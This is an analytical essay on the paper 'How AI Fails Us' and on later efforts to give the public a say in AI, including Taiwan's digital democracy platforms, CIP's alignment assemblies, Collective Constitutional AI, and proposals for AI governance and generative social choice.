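"How AI Fails Us" argues that a belief in autonomous intelligence encourages companies to concentrate resources. Companies that want an AI system to count as intelligent in its own right have reason to put as much as possible inside the machine and involve as few people as possible. The best-known evidence is a comparison with the Soviet Union. According to the paper, Microsoft invested $1 billion in the language model GPT-3 in a single year through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees, or nearly $7 million per employee. The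 paper says that Soviet investment in 1975, divided by the staff of the planning agency Gosplan, gave roughly the same ratio.

"How AI Fails Us" cites no source for these figures, and the comparison is a poor measure of power. Gosplan planned a national economy whose citizens had no alternative supplier, while OpenAI was spending an investor's money in competition with other firms. The paper's broader figures are more useful. AI received more than 14% of the world's venture investment in 2020. The computing power used in large training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew only about 1.6-fold a year. These figures fit the paper's explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that large models are so expensive that few companies can pay for them.

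This part of "How AI Fails Us" makes two objections to central control. The first is that it doesn't work. Planners at Gosplan, the Soviet state planning agency, knew too little about local conditions, so in practice local managers made many of the decisions. The second is that it is unjust, because a small and unrepresentative group decides everyone else's future. AI that could handle far more information than Gosplan would weaken the first objection but strengthen the second, since a company with highly capable AI has more power than one whose AI works poorly.

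Likewise, a worker who loses a job to an excellent machine still loses the income and any bargaining power that came with it. So the paper's case for spreading power and protecting workers holds even though the paper was wrong about AI's capability, and people who expect rapid progress in AI arguably have more reason to accept that case.

### Three lanes of alternative work

"How AI Fails Us" sorted existing alternatives into three lanes, according to how far each departs from the industry's programme. In one lane, mitigation, people accept that autonomous systems are likely and try to limit the damage. They include researchers in ethics, regulation, safety and alignment, and supporters of basic income. The authors valued this work partly because it exposes the industry's faults, but compared it to diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France. They also worried that it could make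 the industry look respectable.

A second group rejects either competition with humans or autonomy, but not both. It includes AlphaFold, schemes to pay people for their data, and GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, which was then a tool for working alongside a human programmer.

The remaining approach breaks with the programme completely. It includes Wikipedia, online deliberation and citizen science projects such as eBird, whose users have uploaded more than a billion records of birds. "How AI Fails Us" gives this approach a long history that includes J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted a "man-computer symbiosis", funded the network that became the internet. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the mouse and on-screen windows as ways to extend human thinking.

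This history is good evidence that computing can be useful without imitating people, but weaker evidence that such technology stays decentralised. Early social networks grew out of sociological ideas, and Google's founders pledged to avoid the dangers of combining advertising with AI-driven optimisation. But "How AI Fails Us" acknowledges that advertising and optimisation came to dominate social networks and that Google may not have kept its promise. It also concedes that it has no overall measure of what pluralist projects have achieved.

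### Taiwan as evidence

The most ambitious example in "How AI Fails Us" is Taiwan, where the civic hacking collective g0v set up vTaiwan after students occupied the parliament in 2014. Volunteers run vTaiwan, using Polis and public meetings to look for agreement on disputed policies. The government has its own platform, Join, where anyone legally registered in Taiwan can start a petition. Officials must give a reasoned response if a petition gets 5,000 supporters. According to the paper, more than half of the country's 24 million citizens had participated in the two platforms.

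This is wrong as a count of participants. *How AI Fails Us* cites Siddarth's earlier report, *Taiwan*, which RadicalxChange published. The report gives "more than half" in the introduction but "almost half" later, based on 10.5 million visitors. In *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy* (2019), Tang gave almost the same number, 10.6 million, for unique visitors to Join alone. Visitors may only have read a page, and web statistics can count a person twice if they use a phone and a computer. In an interview, Tang described more than half of Taiwan's citizens "as visitors" to Join, which is a much weaker claim.

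vTaiwan was far smaller. Weyl and Tang's own chapter on Taiwan, *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, puts it at about 200,000 users at its peak, or 1% of the population. It declined after the pandemic stopped face-to-face meetings. Its best-known consultation, on how to regulate Uber, drew a little over 4,500 people, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* (2022), a review by a German foundation.

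Active participation also appears limited in surveys. Between 2020 and 2025, only 7.4 to 8.1% of people aged 12 and over said they had recently expressed a view on public or political issues through any online channel, official or not, according to the *2025 Taiwan Digital Access Summary Report* from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. In 2015, the year Join opened, a survey reported by the Taipei Times (2015) found that 7.5% expressed opinions online about the government's performance. The questions differ, and neither survey counts everyone who has ever used Join, but there is no sign that the platforms brought millions of people into regular political discussion.

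Join's registered members are not typical of the public either. Taiwan's National Development Council (2020) found in its survey report *109 年公共政策網路參與平臺公民參與情形調查報告* that 82.6% of them were between 20 and 49 and 75.6% had been to university. Four in five had visited ten times or fewer. Tang has said that people of about 15 and 65 participate most, which is hard to reconcile with the ages in the survey.

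The platforms have affected policy, though unevenly. vTaiwan held detailed deliberations on 28 issues, and Weyl and Tang report that 80% led to legislative action. But the government did not have to follow the results, as MIT Technology Review noted in 2018. One policymaker quoted by Democracy Technologies called vTaiwan "a tiger without teeth". On Join, a petition with 6,100 supporters helped end restrictions on menstrual cups. Another, reported in RadicalxChange's *The Missing Half of Open Government*, led officials to redesign the tax-filing system with members of the public.

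Few petitions succeed in this way. By June 2022 people had made 13,853 proposals, of which 289 had reached the threshold for a response. By the end of 2024 there were 20,020, and the ministry counted 346 as "formally adopted". This probably means that they reached the threshold, since the number is close to the earlier 289, in which case even fewer will have changed policy.

Independent researchers have studied which petitions do well. *What Predicts Government Responsiveness* (2020) examined 156 petitions that had received official answers and found that the government had become slower to reply but engaged more with petitioners. Chen examined 262 petitions and interviewed officials and citizens for *When does digital democracy work?* Petitioners were more likely to succeed on new issues, or where the main interest groups already agreed with the government. They were unlikely to succeed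 where social groups were in conflict with the government or experts dominated decisions, which is a serious limit for a movement that wants technology to bridge deep divisions.

Taiwan's experience therefore shows that online deliberation can help settle some policy disputes, especially about technology. But it is a weak test of digital plurality as an alternative direction for AI, because vTaiwan and Join help people make decisions rather than doing the work that AI companies want to automate.

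### The authors' views since 2021

The seven authors are not known to have published a reply to critics of the joint paper. Acemoglu's interviews give the clearest picture of how one of them now sees the argument. He has accepted that AI is capable but kept the paper's other conclusions. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg that the debate should be about corporate power and AI's tendency to displace workers and increase inequality. He still doubted that AGI was close. The paper had called the AI race between the West and China a false one because both were heading towards centralised control. Acemoglu now wants the two sides to cooperate on global rules.

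In August he again called for redirecting AI towards tools that make workers more effective, and for changes to how wages and capital gains are taxed. He had made a similar case in *Redesigning AI*, a Boston Review forum in which Crawford and Brynjolfsson were among the respondents, and he was pleased that Brynjolfsson increasingly agreed with it. In the June interview he said that people were taken in by OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals "because we [critics of the industry] haven't articulated a reasonable alternative", which *How AI Fails Us* had tried to do.

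Some co-authors have moved closer to the mitigation work that "How AI Fails Us" treated as insufficient. Weyl and Evans did so in their 2026 essay with White, and Siddarth did so at CIP and the UK's AI Safety Institute.

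## Giving the public a say in AI

*How AI Fails Us* called for people to help set the goals of technology. Since 2021, members of the movement have worked on this in three quite different ways, all called democratic AI. Some ask ordinary people how an AI model should behave, which is usually called public input. Others want democratic governments to steer the AI industry through law and public investment. Some use AI to help citizens make decisions, whether or not they concern AI.

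CIP has mostly worked on public input, and the Harvard network mostly on governance of the industry. In her talk *AI + Democracy*, Siddarth separated "democracy for AI" from "AI for democracy" and said people tend to focus on public input because it is the "easiest, kind of most shiny" part. Companies also use such language more loosely. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI*, which summarises a post by the researcher Elizabeth Seger, lists wider access to AI tools as one meaning of democratizing AI, but access alone doesn't give people a say in how companies build those tools.

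### Alignment assemblies

In 2023, CIP created what it calls alignment assemblies to find out how public input could shape AI development. CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* describes an early one, for which OpenAI acted as a "committed audience", meaning it agreed to listen but was free to ignore the results. OpenAI sent the assembly's poll to some ChatGPT users, met six participants at a roundtable and considered the findings, according to the Citizens Foundation (2023). Participants cared more about good governance than about any single technical risk. They were especially worried that people would rely too heavily on systems they did not understand, and the recommendations included tests for this.

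### Collective Constitutional AI

CIP's next experiment went further, because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a model on the results. Anthropic had invented a method called Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles, known as a constitution. During training, a grader model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and the model in training is trained to give the preferred kind of response. Anthropic's employees had put together Claude's constitution themselves, and in 2023 the company and CIP asked about 1,000 Americans to produce another.

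Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) reported the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Huang and Siddarth were affiliated with CIP, and the other five authors with Anthropic. All seven thanked Allen, Weyl and Tang for "support and guidance", but none of the three was an author and no Harvard body ran the project.

**Recruiting the panel.** A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and geography, but not race. Participants had to say they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). In pilot studies without this filter, participants were confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues did not expect the filter to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the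 filter required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the panel probably had too many people who were already interested in AI.

**Submitting and voting.** Participants used Polis, the discussion tool also used in Taiwan. The researchers gave them 21 example statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's constitution. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. The panel contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person (reported as 34 in the paper). CIP alone moderated the submissions. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements, and requests that could not be implemented through a constitution, such as that the AI should report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

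**Selecting principles.** Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. The researchers ranked the statements by Polis's bridging score, which multiplies one group's level of support by the other's, and took the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

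*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring makes it less majoritarian than the objection implies. In the raw data, one group was nearly twice as large as the other. If 95% of the larger group and half of the smaller one had backed a statement, about 79% of all participants would have supported it, but it would have scored only 0.475 and failed. The method gives a minority a veto but does not let it add a principle that others reject. People too few or too scattered to form one of the two groups do not get a veto either.

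The method also leaves the hardest questions unanswered. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both failed because the groups disagreed, so the constitution took no position. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between the remaining principles.

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Human raters compared the models in conversation. The researchers converted the raters' choices into scores using Elo, the chess rating system, with an existing Claude model set at zero.

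| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias test (BBQ) | Lower bias in all nine categories | Higher bias in all nine categories |

The main result in the public model's favour is its lower bias. The harmlessness gap favours Anthropic's constitution, but it was only just statistically significant, and the paper's table labels that row "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning.

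About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and the answers of the model trained on it seemed to reflect this. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political survey questions, its answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of real Americans than the other model's were, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attributed this to its more frequent refusals to give an opinion. The experiment shows that a public constitution can change a model without making it less capable, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, so it is unclear whether the model did what the public asked.

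### Global Dialogues and CIP's later work

The models in that experiment are long out of date, and CIP has since moved from writing principles to surveys and tests. Its largest project is Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations launched in February 2025. Every other month, CIP asks about 1,000 people around the world questions on a topic, using software that also collects their reasons. Rounds in 2026 have covered mental health and the distribution of wealth from AI.

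CIP's own accounts of the project differ. *Democracy and AI*, a review published in December 2025, counted six dialogues that year with over 10,000 participants. *How the World Lives with AI*, published in January 2026, counted seven rounds and more than 6,000 people. The December review also reported that 58% of people thought AI could make better decisions for them than their local representatives. The January report gave 37% for a similar question and gave 58% as the share who trusted chatbots more than elected representatives. The 37% figure is more likely to be right, because a round with 1,103 participants, published in August 2026, found 36.6%.

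CIP uses what it learns to build tests of AI models, many of which run on a platform called Weval. For a test of political bias in the United States, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria. In India, CIP worked with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays people across the country for data work, on a set of more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages. CIP's newest evaluation, from October 2026, concerns free expression and involved 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India.

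### What developers changed

Anthropic made one documented change to its products because of the 2023 experiment. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reported a new principle, taken from the public process, that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic credited the principle with reducing stereotype bias and left most of the constitution unchanged.

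In January 2026 Anthropic replaced that constitution with a much longer one. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists its authors as Anthropic staff led by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, along with "several Claude models" and other contributors. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) points out that the 79-page document does not mention the public experiment. Abiri argues that the company's researchers showed that democratic input worked, and its product side then ignored them. He overstates the conflict when he recasts the 50% overlap as 50% divergence, because two lists can differ without contradicting each other. But his basic complaint is sound, because Anthropic was free to drop the public's contribution and did not have to explain why.

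It is harder to tell what CIP's later work has changed. The December review claimed that Weval's evaluations had "influenced model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning" in 2025, and named Meta and Cohere among the users of Global Dialogues. It did not identify any model that a company had altered or describe the alteration. CIP also works closely with the companies it hopes to influence. Anthropic and OpenAI are among its partners, and Huang was a researcher at Anthropic by 2025, according to The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*

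OpenAI has made clearer use of public input in an exercise it ran itself, *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and turned down the rest after an internal review.

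OpenAI did not credit CIP in this work, though people at the two organizations know each other well. Tyna Eloundou, a main contributor to the work, moderated an OpenAI event for a CIP competition where Tang and Hitzig, by then an OpenAI researcher, were judges.

### Governing the industry

The Harvard network's main paper on AI is *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, from January 2024. In it, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) argue that AI policy should advance human flourishing as well as react to harm and punish it. They think flourishing depends on political stability and on people having economic power. They define the different harms and risks of technology, review the frameworks governments already use, set out an alternative called power-sharing liberalism, and derive from it a list of tasks for government.

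Liberals have often given priority to negative liberties, such as free speech, which protect people from interference. The journal version of *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025) presents power-sharing liberalism as also restoring protection for positive liberties, meaning people's freedom to take part in governing. A regulator who cared only about negative liberties might be satisfied once AI products were safe and respected privacy. On Allen's view, that would not be enough if citizens had no share in deciding what the technology was for.

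The paper's six original authors were Allen, Sarah Hubbard, Woojin Lim, Allison Stanger, Shlomit Wagman and Kinney Zalesne, and the journal version added Omoaholo Omoakhalen. Of the seven, only Allen is known to have held a post at CIP, RadicalxChange, the Plurality Institute or Microsoft Research. Zalesne is another link. The Ash Center lists her as a former co-head of corporate strategy at Microsoft, and Huang and colleagues thanked her for help with the constitution experiment. The paper is therefore a product of the Harvard network rather than the wider movement. It is easy to confuse with CIP's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI*, which is a separate document.

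The Allen Lab published *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024), an essay by Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser at the Ash Center. They wrote that debate had dealt only with guardrails and had skipped the question of whether the public wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They cited human cloning as a technology that societies had chosen to hold back. If the public did choose AGI, they thought the only reliably democratic way to build it would be to combine close oversight of companies with a large public developer, an "AI public option". They estimated that this would need at least ten times the commitment of the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing power.

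### AI in democratic decisions

Online consultations can produce thousands of comments, more than any official can read. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish and colleagues (2023) proposed using a language model to reduce them to a few statements that represent the whole range of opinion. Siddarth and Hitzig discussed the paper at a GETTING-Plurality workshop, but it was not a project of the network or CIP.

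The method borrows a fairness standard called justified representation from the theory of elections. Suppose that 100 people have given their views and the final list will have five statements, so each statement should represent about 20 people. Justified representation requires that if any 20 people would all agree with some statement, at least one of them must agree with something on the list. This is weak, since the other 19 might agree with nothing on the list. Fish and colleagues therefore strengthened it. They assign 20 people to each statement, and no 20 people may all rate the same alternative at a certain level, such as "mostly agree", while all rating their assigned statements below that level.

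The process builds the list one statement at a time. The language model looks for the statement that a group of 20 among the 100 people would like best, judged by the group's least satisfied member. The process then sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement. This works because any better alternative shared by 20 people would have been available when the first of them was assigned a statement, since all 20 were still unassigned. The process would have chosen that alternative or one that the people assigned liked at least as much.

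The proof assumes that the model can perfectly predict how far people would agree with statements they have never seen, and write the best possible statement for a group. Fish and colleagues tested their system and found that it consistently produced statements with high agreement. They used it to draw up five statements on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), describes these statements as a faithful picture of American opinion. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the method the only one so far with a provable guarantee of representation.

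Fish and colleagues give every large enough group its own statement. Their aim is nearly the opposite of that of Huang and colleagues, whose constitution experiment kept only what both opinion groups accepted. Separate statements are better for showing a legislature where people differ, but they do not settle what a model should do when the statements conflict.

Lazar and Pascal warn that if AI became better than people at most tasks of government, officials and voters would be tempted to let it set priorities as well as carry them out. They doubt that human oversight would prevent this, because people who supervise automated systems tend to stop paying attention. CIP's surveys partly support this worry, since more than a third of respondents thought AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives. But in the August 2026 round, people also strongly preferred AI that helps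 them understand issues and make their own choices.

### Is public input democratic control?

Lazar and Pascal accept that public input has improved AI models, but they object that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because a company that invites input still decides where it is welcome. They expect the public interest to conflict with investors' returns at many points, such as the choice of training data. Once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, they expect the investors to win.

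The experiments support this. Anthropic asked the public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and OpenAI chose the prompts that its participants saw. Neither company asked the public whether it should build a more powerful model or whom it should sell to. Abiri notes that Anthropic's 2026 constitution does not govern all the models the company supplies to the American military, so even a constitution written entirely by the public might not have covered the highest-stakes uses.

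A company could answer that a thousand people are too few to bind anyone, which is a fair point about the panels held so far. Anthropic's consisted of Americans who followed AI news. OpenAI's participants all had to read English, and OpenAI did not check with them that its final proposals matched what they meant. A larger and better panel would solve these problems, but it would have no authority unless the company agreed in advance to follow its decisions or a law required the company to do so.

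The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more participation is the right goal. *Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich 2022) argues that the case for participation is weak, and that participation duplicates existing institutions and uses up resources in ways that create new injustices. He adds that the public can overlook moral problems, and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. He would rather democratize the agencies that already govern.

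Some of this is persuasive. A panel chosen to match the population will contain few members of any small group that a model might harm, and most people don't have time to advise every developer. The claim about weak grounds is less persuasive now. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) replies, in effect, that AI may give its owners unprecedented power, and that common reasons for having democracy include legitimising power and preventing domination. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments they consider initially plausible but mistaken, though they grant that people still disagree about what democratising AI means.

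Himmelreich's preference for existing institutions is also compatible with much of what the Harvard network wants. He and Allen would both look to government for authority over AI, and a regulator could use panels like CIP's to find out what people think before making binding rules. Huang and colleagues did not claim that their experiment could replace such rules. They warned that it left out decisions about how AI companies are run and could do harm by distracting people from those decisions.
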